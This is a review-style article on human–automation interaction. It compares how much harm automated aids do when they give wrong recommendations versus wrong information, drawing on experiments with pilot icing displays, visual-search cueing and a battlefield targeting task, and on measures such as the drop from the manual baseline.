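# Wrong recommendations and wrong information: what each costs the people who rely on automated aids

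## Two kinds of automated help, and how the cost of an error is measured

An automated aid is a machine or program that takes over part of a task while a person stays responsible for the outcome. Pilots use aids that warn of ice on the wings, radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and control-room operators use alarm systems that identify the fault behind a warning light. Psychologists and engineers have studied such aids for about half a century, in a field they call human–automation interaction. They have repeatedly found that an aid that is usually right improves people's performance but can mislead them when it is wrong.

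How badly an automated aid misleads people when it is wrong may depend on the kind of help it gives. Some aids only supply information about a situation, while others recommend what to do about it. Many researchers think a wrong recommendation does more damage than wrong information, so they advise designers to let the machine describe the situation and leave the choice to the person. The experimental evidence for this advice is more mixed than its popularity suggests, partly because researchers have measured "damage" in several ways.

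### From a warning to a treatment

Suppose a hospital patient's heart rate is climbing and their blood pressure is falling. A monitoring program compares the readings with normal ranges and sets off a warning at the nurses' station. It combines the readings with laboratory results and displays a diagnosis of sepsis, the body's dangerous overreaction to an infection. It then recommends treatment with an antibiotic and fluids through a drip. Finally, it starts an infusion pump to deliver the treatment.

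These steps follow the model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. In the model, the warning is part of information acquisition, the diagnosis is part of information analysis, the recommended drip is part of decision and action selection, and the running pump is part of action implementation. An aid can help with one stage and not the others. For instance, a doctor may diagnose a patient unaided and then ask a program for a treatment plan.

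The boundary that matters for the comparison runs between the diagnosis and the recommendation. Information automation gathers, filters, highlights or interprets information, and leaves the choice of action to the person. Decision automation ranks, recommends or selects an action, whether or not the person must approve it. A program that displays "sepsis" and stops there is information automation. Once it adds "give this antibiotic", it has become decision automation, and it remains so if it also starts the pump. (A pump that merely delivers a dose chosen by a nurse does neither job, and the comparison leaves it out.)

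Researchers still sort new tools this way. Medication reconciliation means establishing which drugs a patient really takes and resolving any mismatch with other records. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of AI tools for this work, assigns gathering the drug history to the model's first stage, identifying discrepancies to the second, and deciding how to resolve them to the third. Under this scheme, software that flags a missing blood-pressure pill is information automation, while software that proposes restoring the pill is decision automation.

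The two kinds of aid differ in what they display, but people readily infer more than is displayed. When a diagnosis has a single standard treatment, telling a doctor that the patient has sepsis is nearly the same as recommending antibiotics, so the two kinds of aid may differ very little in their effects. It is also easier to establish that a diagnosis is wrong than that a recommendation is. The patient either has sepsis or does not, but whether a treatment is wrong depends on how its benefits and risks are weighed, and a careful doctor might weigh them differently from the program's designers. Experimenters usually avoid this difficulty by setting tasks in which each case has one correct action.

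### When the aid is wrong and when it is gone

Suppose the patient has no infection but is bleeding internally, which can also raise the heart rate and lower the blood pressure. The program still displays "sepsis". This is wrong output, where the aid keeps working but gives a false cue, diagnosis or recommendation. If the program instead crashes and the doctor must work out the diagnosis alone, this is loss of the aid.

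A crash and a false diagnosis both count as "automation failure" in much of the literature, but they require different things of the doctor. After a crash, the doctor needs to still be able to diagnose by hand and to know enough about the patient to take over. When the aid gives a false diagnosis, the doctor needs to notice that it contradicts other evidence and give that evidence enough weight. A doctor could easily be good at one of these and poor at the other.

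An experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of wrong advice and missing advice. Participants ran a simulated process-control task, some with a decision aid and some without. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, long enough for people to come to depend on it, and then without warning gave one group wrong advice and another group none. In earlier comparisons, the two kinds of error had also differed in how much people expected them. To avoid this, the experiment gave each group a single unexpected failure. Missing advice slowed people down and made their diagnoses somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

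The result is a good reason to treat the two failures separately, but it does not directly show whether recommendations are more dangerous than information, because the experimenters varied how the aid failed and not the kind of help it gave. Answering that question requires an experiment with several kinds of aid and both kinds of failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran one with a simulated life-support system. Their aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults over three blocks of work and then gave a false diagnosis for one more. In the next block the experimenters withdrew the aids, so everyone had to find and manage the faults by hand. The two tests ranked the aids differently, so a researcher could not have inferred the result of one from the other.

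Many studies test only one kind of failure. In a pooled analysis of 18 experiments, for example, the main measure of failure is how well people work by hand after the aid has broken down. Researchers also disagree about what counts as "failure". *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) attributes the confusion to how rarely anyone defines the concept explicitly, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge an overly narrow definition. Wrong output is the relevant failure when comparing the harm done by recommendations and by information. A crashed program gives no recommendation or diagnosis that could mislead people, so evidence from losing the aid can at most support a different claim, about skills and awareness fading while a machine does the work.

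### Commission errors, omission errors and automation bias

A person makes a commission error by following an aid's output when it is wrong, as when a doctor reads "sepsis", orders antibiotics and overlooks the bleeding. With decision automation, following the aid means carrying out or approving the action it recommends. With information automation, it means choosing an action that would suit the false diagnosis. A fair comparison of the two therefore has to look at what people finally did, not whether they agreed with the display.

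An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. For example, a patient's blood pressure falls, the monitor sounds no alarm, and a nurse who has come to rely on its alarms does not look. If the monitor is still running, its silence amounts to a false all-clear and so counts as wrong output. If the monitor has crashed and nobody has noticed, the nurse is in the same situation, but the failure is a loss of the aid. Omission errors, unlike commission errors, can therefore result from either wrong output or loss of the aid. The comparison between recommendations and information depends mainly on commission errors, where the person has something false to follow.

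Researchers attribute both errors to automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Manzey and colleagues trace the term to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who used it in 1996 for decisions that rely on automatically generated advice instead of a thorough review of the available information. The idea has since spread to AI policy. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define it as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and warn that it can erode users' ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

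Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system too little because it has worked well so far. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. People can follow a wrong aid because they are complacent and don't check it, or they can check it and still follow it.

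Automation bias is distinct from error. A doctor who accepts a program's every diagnosis without checking it shows automation bias, but makes no error until the program does. A doctor who agrees with a false diagnosis may have examined the patient thoroughly and reached the same mistaken view independently. To attribute an error to the aid, an experimenter has to know how people do on the same case without it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report in NASA's archive, gave exactly the same events to people with and without an aid. From this comparison, the researchers concluded that having the aid caused the omission errors, and that a general human tendency to miss things was not enough to explain them.

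### Two measures of cost

The performance of people who have no aid is the manual baseline, and whether a researcher uses it can change the verdict on an aid. Let *M* stand for the manual baseline, *R* for the accuracy of aided people when the aid is right, and *W* for their accuracy when the aid is wrong. One can then express the cost of a wrong aid in either of two ways:

- the right-to-wrong drop, *W* − *R*, which compares aided people with themselves on the aid's good and bad cases;
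- the shortfall against the manual baseline, *W* − *M*, which compares them with people who never had the aid.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose doctors with no aid choose the right treatment in 70% of cases. One hospital gives its doctors an aid that displays a diagnosis, and another gives its doctors one that recommends a treatment.

| | Aid right (*R*) | Aid wrong (*W*) | Right-to-wrong drop (*W* − *R*) | Shortfall against the baseline of 70% (*W* − *M*) |
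|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information aid | 80% | 55% | −25 points | −15 points |
| Decision aid | 95% | 60% | −35 points | −10 points |

By the right-to-wrong drop, the decision aid is the more costly of the two, by 10 points. By the shortfall against the manual baseline, the information aid is the more costly, by 5 points. The reason lies in a small piece of algebra:

*W* − *R* = (*W* − *M*) − (*R* − *M*)

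The drop is therefore the harm the aid does when wrong plus the benefit it brings when right: 10 + 25 = 35 points for the decision aid, and 15 + 10 = 25 for the information aid. The decision aid looks worse by this measure only because it helps more when it is right. A hospital that chose the information aid for its smaller drop would have less accurate doctors both when the aid was right (80% against 95%) and when it was wrong (55% against 60%).

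The right-to-wrong drop shows how strongly people's accuracy depends on the quality of the aid, and a large drop is a fair sign that they rely on it heavily. But it doesn't show whether they would have done better without the aid, which is what most people mean when they call a wrong recommendation harmful. For example, the NASA report describes a modest gain on events where the aid made no error: accuracy was 88.67% with the aid and 83.68% without it. That five-point gain would increase the right-to-wrong drop but would not change the shortfall.

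Some studies report all three numbers. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, which investigates whether a genetic difference affects how people use computer advice, gives accuracy for the task done by hand and for the good and bad trials of an aid that was right 80% of the time. People were slower and less accurate on the bad trials than on the good ones. That difference in accuracy is the right-to-wrong drop. To find the shortfall, a reader has to compare accuracy on the bad trials with the manual figure.

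The manual baseline should come from the cases on which the aid fails, because aids often go wrong on unusual cases, which people find hard too. Suppose that the doctors with no aid are right in 70% of all cases but in only 58% of those the program gets wrong. The decision aid's shortfall of 10 points then becomes an advantage of 2, and the information aid's shortfall falls from 15 points to 3. Manzey and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a group without an aid the same fault that the aids misdiagnosed.

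Neither measure reflects the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct. An aid with a large shortfall may still be well worth having if it errs only once in a thousand cases. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of reliability and task difficulty, cites earlier work that puts the critical range at about 70–75%, below which people may do worse with an aid than with none. A comparison of how much harm two aids' errors do should therefore hold reliability equal. Otherwise people may trust one aid more simply because it is right more often.

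### The claim to test

The claim is that when two equally reliable aids support the same task and both are wrong about the same case, people who receive a recommendation fall further below the manual baseline than people who receive only information.

Experimenters can seldom test a wrong recommendation on its own, because an aid that recommends an action usually displays its diagnosis too. Instead, they often compare a false diagnosis alone with a false diagnosis plus a recommendation of the wrong action that follows from it. Any extra harm then comes from adding the recommendation. Designers typically face the same choice of whether to add a recommendation to a diagnosis.

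The clearest evidence against the claim that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information would be an experiment in which wrong information pulled people at least as far below the baseline as a wrong recommendation did. If both pulled people equally far below it, a larger drop in performance between right and wrong advice from the decision aid would not support the claim, because the whole difference could come from how much the aid helps when it is right. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding a reversal, especially in small experiments. With 14 people in each group, an experiment would miss a real difference between 40% and 60% of people misled far more often than not.

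## Aircraft identification and in-flight icing: saying what is happening against saying what to do

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, made the first direct comparison between aids that describe the situation and aids that recommend what to do. Four groups of participants identified aircraft with status information, a recommendation, both, or neither. Every form of help improved performance while it was reliable. When the aids erred, both groups that saw a recommendation did markedly worse than the group that saw only status information.

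Comparing the people who had both displays with the status-only group shows the effect of adding a recommendation to status information. Those with both displays could check the recommendation against the status information, but they still did markedly worse, so having that information was not enough to cancel the recommendation's influence.

The result also holds up when one measures harm against the manual baseline. All the aided groups share the same baseline *M*, so it drops out when one aid's shortfall is subtracted from another's:

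(*W*<sub>recommendation</sub> − *M*) − (*W*<sub>status</sub> − *M*) = *W*<sub>recommendation</sub> − *W*<sub>status</sub>

A group that does worse when the aid is wrong therefore has the larger shortfall, however much the aid helped in other cases. But this ranking doesn't show whether the status display did any harm. People who saw wrong status information could have done worse than the unaided group, equally well, or slightly better, and the recommendation groups would still have come last. An experiment with professional pilots and airline-type equipment gave clearer evidence on this question, and it was unfavorable to status displays.

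### Why it matters where the ice is

Ice on an aircraft is dangerous mainly because it can cause a stall. A wing produces lift while air flows smoothly over it. If the wing meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack), the flow breaks away and the wing loses much of its lift. According to *AC 91-74B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide to flying in icing conditions, ice greatly lowers the angle at which this happens. A wing that seemed fine in cruise may therefore stall when the pilot slows to land.

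The tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft, can stall too. It normally pushes the tail down, which keeps the nose up. If ice makes it stall, the tail loses that downward push and the nose drops. The tailplane is thinner than the wings, so it collects ice more readily, and pilots often can't see it from the cockpit.

The nose drops in either kind of stall, so a pilot can easily mistake one for the other, but the remedies are opposites. The table combines the recovery steps in NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* with those that Boldmethod, a pilot training site, gives for an ordinary wing stall.

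| | Wing stall | Tailplane stall |
|---|---|---|
| Control yoke | Relax the pull or push forward | Pull back |
| Engine power | Add power | Keep it steady or reduce it |
| Where the pilot feels buffeting | In the airframe | In the controls |

Pulling back on the yoke helps an iced tailplane by reducing its angle of attack, but it increases the wing's. Adding power speeds the aircraft up and usually brings the tailplane closer to a stall. NASA also tells pilots to retract the flaps, the wing panels extended for landing, because a tail stall usually follows full flap extension. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other will therefore make it worse by using the wrong recovery.

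Pilots can tell which surface is stalling mainly by feel. Near a tailplane stall, the controls feel light or shake, and the aircraft becomes difficult to trim, which means balancing it so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the yoke. The pilots' association AOPA advises pilots to use these sensations to tell a tailplane stall from a wing stall. They are easy to miss with the autopilot on because the pilot's hands are off the controls.

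Most pilots have also had far more practice recovering from a wing stall than from a tail stall. According to NASA, the tail-stall recovery is the opposite of the one they have learned for the wing, and AOPA notes that flight-training textbooks seldom cover it. Pilots don't seem to make much use of bodily cues either. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% of the 386 who replied named visual checks as their main way of detecting ice. The researchers had sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so the pilots who answered may not be typical, but the result may help explain why an aid that reports on the tailplane would be attractive.

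### Twenty approaches with an unreliable aid

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested such an aid as part of the same research programme. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine: one with no aid, one with a status display and one with a command display, which shows what to do. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches and on the tailplane in another eight, and no ice formed in the other four. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that comes with real ice, so pilots had evidence against the display when it was wrong.

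The status display showed where the ice was and left the pilot to choose the response. Descriptions of the command display differ slightly. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, write that it gave pilots the appropriate response, while Manzey and colleagues write that it gave them both the location of the ice and the response. The experiment tests the effect of adding a recommendation to a diagnosis if Manzey's description is right, or of replacing the diagnosis with a recommendation if Bragg's is.

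The information was correct 70% of the time, which would come to about six errors per pilot over 20 approaches. That is a lot for a safety system, but one error per pilot would have given Sarter and Schroeder very little to analyse. They also varied when the ice appeared, how familiar the icing condition was, and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

Pilots handled the ice better when either display gave accurate information, but did worse than pilots with no display when the information was inaccurate. Their performance suffered particularly with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar (most likely tailplane icing, since pilots rarely train for it). According to Manzey and colleagues, this was mainly because pilots followed the aid even though what they could feel contradicted it.

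In many experiments on automation bias, people can avoid contrary evidence by not looking for it. Here, at least when flying by hand, pilots could feel the shaking whether or not they had decided to check the aid, so failing to gather evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some pilots probably felt the buffeting and gave it too little weight, or did not recognise what it meant. An unfamiliar kind of icing would make both more likely, since a pilot who has never felt a tailplane stall has little reason to trust a sensation over an instrument.

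### How much of the harm came from the recommendation?

Bragg and colleagues report that the pilots stalled 30.00% of the time without an aid, 18.08% with accurate information, and 88.89% with inaccurate information.

The previous section's calculation applies to these figures, with the signs reversed because a stall is a bad outcome. The difference between right and wrong information is 70.81 points (88.89 − 18.08). Compared with having no aid, accurate information gave a benefit of 11.92 points (30.00 − 18.08), and wrong information did 58.89 points of harm (88.89 − 30.00), about five-sixths of the difference.

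At 70% reliability, the errors also outweighed the benefits. The expected stall rate for aided pilots is

0.70 × 18.08% + 0.30 × 88.89% ≈ 39%,

against 30% without an aid. With the same stall rates, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. That is well above the 70–75% sometimes quoted as the critical range, because one error here did about five times as much damage as one correct output did good. The 83% should be taken as a rough guide only. Pilots who had a more reliable aid would probably trust it more, and might then follow its rare errors even more readily.

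Bragg and colleagues don't split the stall figures by display, so one cannot read off how much worse the command display was. It is possible to put a limit on it, though. Suppose that 88.89% is the average for the two aided groups, with equal weight on each. The command group cannot have stalled more than 100% of the time, so the status group must have stalled at least 77.78% of the time:

(100% + 77.78%) / 2 = 88.89%

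On that assumption, a wrong status display raised the stall rate by at least 48 points over the baseline, and the command display added at most another 22. Most of the extra stalls would then have come from giving pilots false information, and fewer from also telling them what to do.

This doesn't contradict Sarter and Schroeder's finding that the command display was worse. Manzey and colleagues describe the difference between the displays as how readily pilots followed the aid against the evidence of their senses. Two groups can differ in that and still have similar stall rates, because the rates can't differ much when nearly everyone stalls.

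Manzey and colleagues report the finding as an interaction, in which going from accurate to inaccurate information hurt performance more with the command display than with the status display. This compares the size of the two drops, so it doesn't show which display left pilots further below the baseline. Bragg and colleagues write more directly that a status display leads to fewer errors when the information is inaccurate. Fewer errors on those approaches means a smaller shortfall from the baseline, so the claim that wrong recommendations do more harm still holds.

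The status display's advantage could also come from pilots' mistakes rather than their alertness. The icing task has two main responses, and they are opposites. A pilot with a status display has to translate "ice on the tailplane" into "pull back", and will sometimes get this wrong, particularly if the recovery is unfamiliar. If pilots always believed the display but translated it correctly only 90% of the time, they would choose the right response in 90% of cases when the display was right. They would also choose it in 10% of cases when the display named the wrong surface, because their mistake would cancel the display's. Equally trusting pilots with a command display, who have nothing to translate, would score 100% and 0%. The status display would therefore look safer when wrong, even though neither group had checked whether the display was right.

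If that were the only difference between the displays, pilots using the command display would do better than those using the status display when the information was right, and worse by the same amount when it was wrong. If the status display encouraged checking, its advantage on the inaccurate approaches would be larger than its disadvantage on the accurate ones. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need the results for each display on each kind of approach, and a measure of how well unaided pilots matched the recovery to the ice.

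### What nine pilots per group can establish

The comparison between accurate and inaccurate information is the most reliable part of the experiment. Every aided pilot received both, so a skilful or careless pilot affects both sides equally.

The comparison with the baseline is less secure, because it involves different people, but the gap is so wide that chance is a poor explanation. As a deliberately harsh test, one can ignore the repeated approaches and count each pilot once. The stall rates then correspond roughly to 3 of 9 unaided pilots and 16 of 18 aided pilots with a wrong display. If the display made no difference, a split at least that uneven would turn up less than once in a hundred experiments. (This again assumes that the figure for inaccurate information covers both displays.)

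The comparison between the two displays is weaker. With nine people in each group, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, large enough for the average pilot in the better group to outperform some 92% of the other group. Smaller differences would often go unnoticed. The repeated approaches measure each pilot more reliably, but nine pilots tested repeatedly are not equivalent to 54 pilots. If two or three unusually trusting pilots happened to be in the command group, each would be misled repeatedly, and the group would perform poorly for reasons unrelated to its display.

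The largest possible gap in stall rates, 78% against 100%, corresponds to 7 of 9 pilots against 9 of 9. Under the same harsh test, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. Sarter and Schroeder had more data than this and did detect a difference, so the test isn't a reason to dismiss their result, but it does mean the size of the difference is very uncertain. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because they are likely to miss an effect that happens to look small.

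The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that both displays did harm when wrong, and moderate evidence that the command display did more harm. Crocoll and Coury found the same ranking with a different task, which makes it more believable than either result alone. Experiments that varied reliability could show how much the ranking depends on an aid being wrong as often as 30% of the time.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the decision aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, writing about the same experiment, suggested that a command display may be better when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even if it may sometimes lead to a wrong action. They preferred a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time to decide.

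These two conditions can conflict. The pilot of an iced aircraft close to the ground has very little time, which favours the command display, but the wrong recovery could be fatal, which favours the status display. The advice is easier to apply to ice that builds up slowly at altitude, where the pilot has time to compare the display with how the aircraft is handling. A designer who chooses a status display for that reason still has to deal with the harm it does when it is wrong.

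### Showing pilots how confident the aid is

One way to reduce that harm is to warn people when the aid is likely to be wrong. An overall figure such as "70% reliable" doesn't help much, because it is the same on every approach and a pilot can't tell from it which diagnoses are wrong.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a decision aid's confidence in its own output. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The researchers told half of them only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

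The pilots shown updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. These reversals may be how the display helped. A pilot who trusts the aid completely may respond to a failed recovery by doing the same thing harder, such as pushing further forward. Seeing that the aid is unsure gives the pilot a reason to suspect that the ice is on the other surface and that the opposite recovery is needed, so the pilot can still recover after following a wrong aid at first.

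Warning pilots that the aid's advice was doubtful reduced stalls overall, but that result doesn't show whether the benefit was similar for status and command displays or came mostly from one of them. Command displays might benefit more, because pilots follow them more readily and so have more need of a warning. But status displays might benefit more because a pilot who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful can look for evidence about where the ice is, whereas one who learns that "pull back" is doubtful must first work out what diagnosis the command is based on.

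Both groups also had an aid, so the difference between them shows that updated confidence was better than a fixed reliability figure, but not that it eliminated the harm. Stalls could have become much less frequent and still been more common than among unaided pilots. For instance, halving the stall rate under inaccurate information in the earlier experiment would have lowered it to about 44%, still well above the 30% baseline.

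A confidence display is also useful only to the extent that the aid's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If a program reports high confidence that the ice is on the wing when it is on the tail, the display gives the pilot one more reason to ignore the shaking in the controls. When the benefit depends on reversing a failed response, the pilot also needs time for a second attempt. Boldmethod warns that, in extreme conditions, recovery from a tailplane stall on final approach may be impossible because the aircraft is too low.

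## Target search and targeting: the comparison at different reliabilities

The icing display was wrong on 30% of approaches, far more often than most designers would accept. People tend to rely more on an aid that is usually right, so each error may do more harm as errors become rarer. Researchers have examined this with two simulated military tasks, searching a display for a target and choosing which enemy unit to attack.

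### Searching for a symbol

Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002), in *The Application of a Qualitative Model of Human-Interaction with Automation*, gave 24 people two and a half seconds to decide whether a particular symbol was present among 10, 20 or 30 items on a screen. People searched with no cue, with a cue that marked a location (information automation), with a cue that read "fire" or "no fire" (decision automation), or with both cues. The cues were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. Each person worked at only one of these levels, so there were about eight people per level.

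The location cue improved accuracy at every reliability, even when it was wrong half the time. The action cue alone raised accuracy above the no-cue level only at 90% reliability, made almost no difference at 70%, and lowered accuracy at 50%. Accuracy with both cues fell at 70% and 50%.

These results seem to favour information over recommendations, but the accuracy figures pool the trials with right cues and the trials with wrong ones. If *r* is the cue's reliability, the pooled accuracy is

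*rR* + (1 − *r*)*W*,

and a high value can conceal a very low *W*. Suppose people are right 80% of the time with no cue, and a location cue that is 70% reliable raises this to 84%. If they score 96% when the cue is right, they must score only 56% when it is wrong:

0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 56% = 84%

In this invented case, people perform 24 points below the manual baseline when the cue is wrong, even though the cue helps them overall. The real location cue's good results at 50% reliability therefore show that it was worth having, but its errors may still have done harm.

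The two cues also carry different amounts of information at the same reliability. With 30 items on the screen, a location cue that is right half the time raises the chance that the target is at the marked spot from about 3% to 50%, but a "fire" or "no fire" cue that is right half the time is no better than chance.

Information theory expresses this difference in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the target is one of *n* items, and wrong location cues fall equally often on each of the others, the location cue supplies

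log<sub>2</sub> *n* − *H*(*r*) − (1 − *r*) log<sub>2</sub>(*n* − 1)

bits, where *H*(*r*) = −*r* log<sub>2</sub> *r* − (1 − *r*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*) is the uncertainty about whether the cue is right. The action cue supplies 1 − *H*(*r*) bits if "fire" and "no fire" are correct equally often.

| Reliability | Location cue, 10 items | Location cue, 30 items | Action cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 bits | 4.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
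| 70% | 1.5 bits | 2.6 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 50% | 0.7 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |

On these assumptions, the location cue at its least reliable carries more information than the action cue at its most reliable. The table is only a rough comparison, because one cue concerns where the target is and the other what to do about it. But it shows that two aids with the same percentage of correct outputs can differ greatly in how much help they offer, and a fair comparison also has to allow for that.

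The location cue is also much easier to check. A person can look at the marked spot and see at once whether the target is there. To check a "fire" cue, the person has to search the display for the target, and once they find it they no longer need the cue. Response times fit this explanation. At every reliability, people with the action cue took about as long as people with no cue, while people with the location cue got faster as it became more reliable. Most people probably searched the display regardless of the action cue, though it must have influenced them somewhat, since it lowered their accuracy at 50% reliability.

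The most relevant comparison is between the location cue alone and both cues together, because they differ only in the added recommendation. A correct "fire" cue is unlikely to have made people worse at responding to a target that the location cue had already marked correctly. The poorer performance at 70% and 50% reliability therefore probably came from trials on which at least one cue was wrong. This gives some support to the claim that adding a recommendation makes errors more harmful, but it is an inference from pooled scores in small groups.

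### When the location cue is wrong

Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman separated right and wrong cues in another experiment with the same task (*Effects of Information Automation and Decision-Aiding Cueing*, 2002). Compared with no cue, both the location cue and the action cue raised accuracy when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong cues was larger for the location cue.

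This is the reverse of what Crocoll and Coury found with aircraft identification. However, the reversal is in the drop in performance between right and wrong aid, which includes the benefit of a correct cue. A correct location cue is very helpful when time is short, so it could produce the larger drop even if a wrong cue doesn't leave people further below the baseline. Even so, the experiment is clear evidence that wrong information can make people perform worse than they would with no aid.

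The harm from wrong cues seems to come mainly from lost time. *Effects of Automated Cueing on Decision Implementation in a Visual Search Task* (Galster, Bolia, Roe and colleagues, 2001) tested the location cue with 10 or 20 other items on the screen. Wrong cues reduced accuracy only on the fuller screen. They also slowed correct answers, and more trials ended with no answer, particularly on the fuller screen. Someone who looks first in the wrong place has less of the two and a half seconds left to search everywhere else, and a fuller screen takes longer to search.

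In the icing task, pilots often had more than a minute from when the ice began to form, so they had time to recover if they looked at the wrong thing first. Their main difficulty was judging what the evidence meant and choosing a response. In the search task, almost all the difficulty is in finding the target, and people respond as soon as they find it. A false location would therefore plausibly do more damage there than in the cockpit.

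### Targets that nobody marked

An accurate location cue can also do harm by drawing attention away from anything unmarked. Yeh, Wickens and colleagues studied this in a series of experiments on displays for soldiers. In one, 16 military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets in the terrain below. The display marked some targets with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. The cues helped people find expected targets but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones.

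Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling. Suppose the display correctly marks a tank but not a more dangerous missile launcher nearby. A soldier who sees the marker, finds the tank and moves on has made an omission error. The soldier has treated the absence of a second marker as a sign that there is nothing else to find.

The amount of tunnelling depends on how reliable the cues are. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people detected an unexpected target beside a marked object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. In the experiment with the unmanned aircraft, the less reliable cues caused less tunnelling but also helped people less in finding expected targets. People apparently searched more of the scene for themselves when they knew that the markers could be wrong.

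*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis on visual search, also found that task-relevant cues drew people's attention and made them worse at finding uncued targets. The results were very similar in virtual reality. Irrelevant cues added clutter, which in some searches may make people more likely to miss things in plain view.

How a display presents a cue also matters. Yeh, Wickens and colleagues found that soldiers benefited more from cues superimposed on their view of the scene than from similar cues on a display they had to look down at. But the overlay also made small uncued targets harder to detect, so a display that delivers information better can make people worse at noticing what it omits.

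None of these displays recommended an action. But even a person who is free to choose between the tank and the missile launcher can't compare them if they never look at the launcher. Leaving the decision to a person protects against the aid's errors only if that person has seen enough to decide well.

### Four aids for one targeting decision

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared information and decision aids at two levels of reliability. The 18 participants looked at a battlefield map, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit, and chose a friendly unit to attack it.

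*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, which reports a later experiment with a version of the same task, shows how much work this involves. Under the rules it describes, only artillery could attack, and only if the enemy was within 20 km. The closest pairing of artillery and enemy took priority, and distance from headquarters settled any tie. People had 10 seconds to choose from the 18 possible pairings of six artillery units and three enemy units.

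The aids in the 2007 experiment took over different amounts of this work, as Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*.

| Aid | What the person saw |
|---|---|
| Information automation | Possible pairings, with details such as the distance between the units and their distance from headquarters |
| Low decision automation | All possible pairings in order of priority |
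| Medium decision automation | The top three pairings |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When they were right, they all improved accuracy, but the decision aids improved it more than the information aid did, and the single best pairing improved it most. Correct decision aids also made people significantly faster, which matters in a task where the enemy may move or shoot first.

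The order reversed when the aids were wrong. At 80% reliability, a wrong output from any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than a wrong output from the information aid. At 60% reliability, wrong outputs from both kinds of aid reduced accuracy.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo write that only the decision aids in the experiment harmed performance when wrong, and that the effect was weaker at 60% reliability. This fits the result at 80% but leaves out the harm from wrong information at 60%. The omission matters because they use the experiment to argue that designers can automate information much more fully than decisions.

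These comparisons are mainly between right and wrong outputs, so the larger benefit of correct decision aids explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. In a 2002 conference paper on the same task, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that wrong decision aids pushed performance below the manual level. Correct information aids raised performance above that level, so if their errors caused little or no drop, performance would have stayed close to where the correct aids had raised it. At the higher reliability, then, the decision aids probably did more harm by the shortfall measure too.

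The most surprising result is that accuracy fell sharply when the low decision aid ranked a wrong pairing first, even though it listed every possible pairing and the right answer was still on the screen. A ranking can apparently mislead people much as a single recommendation does, which is a good reason to count both as decision automation.

The experiment can't quite isolate the effect of ranking. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that the information aid did better partly because it didn't hide the raw data. If the decision aids displayed pairings without the distances, people gained a recommendation but lost a convenient way to check it. They could still compare the units on the map, but that takes longer than reading a list of numbers.

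The errors may not have been equally serious either. A wrong "best pairing" is always a wrong answer, but a wrong distance in a list leads to a wrong answer only if it makes another pairing look better than the correct one. If the closest pair is 6 km apart and the next closest is 12 km apart, displaying the first distance as 9 km still leaves that pair looking closest. For a fair comparison of the two kinds of aid, every piece of false information would have to point to a wrong choice.

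### How much a wrong recommendation costs in this task

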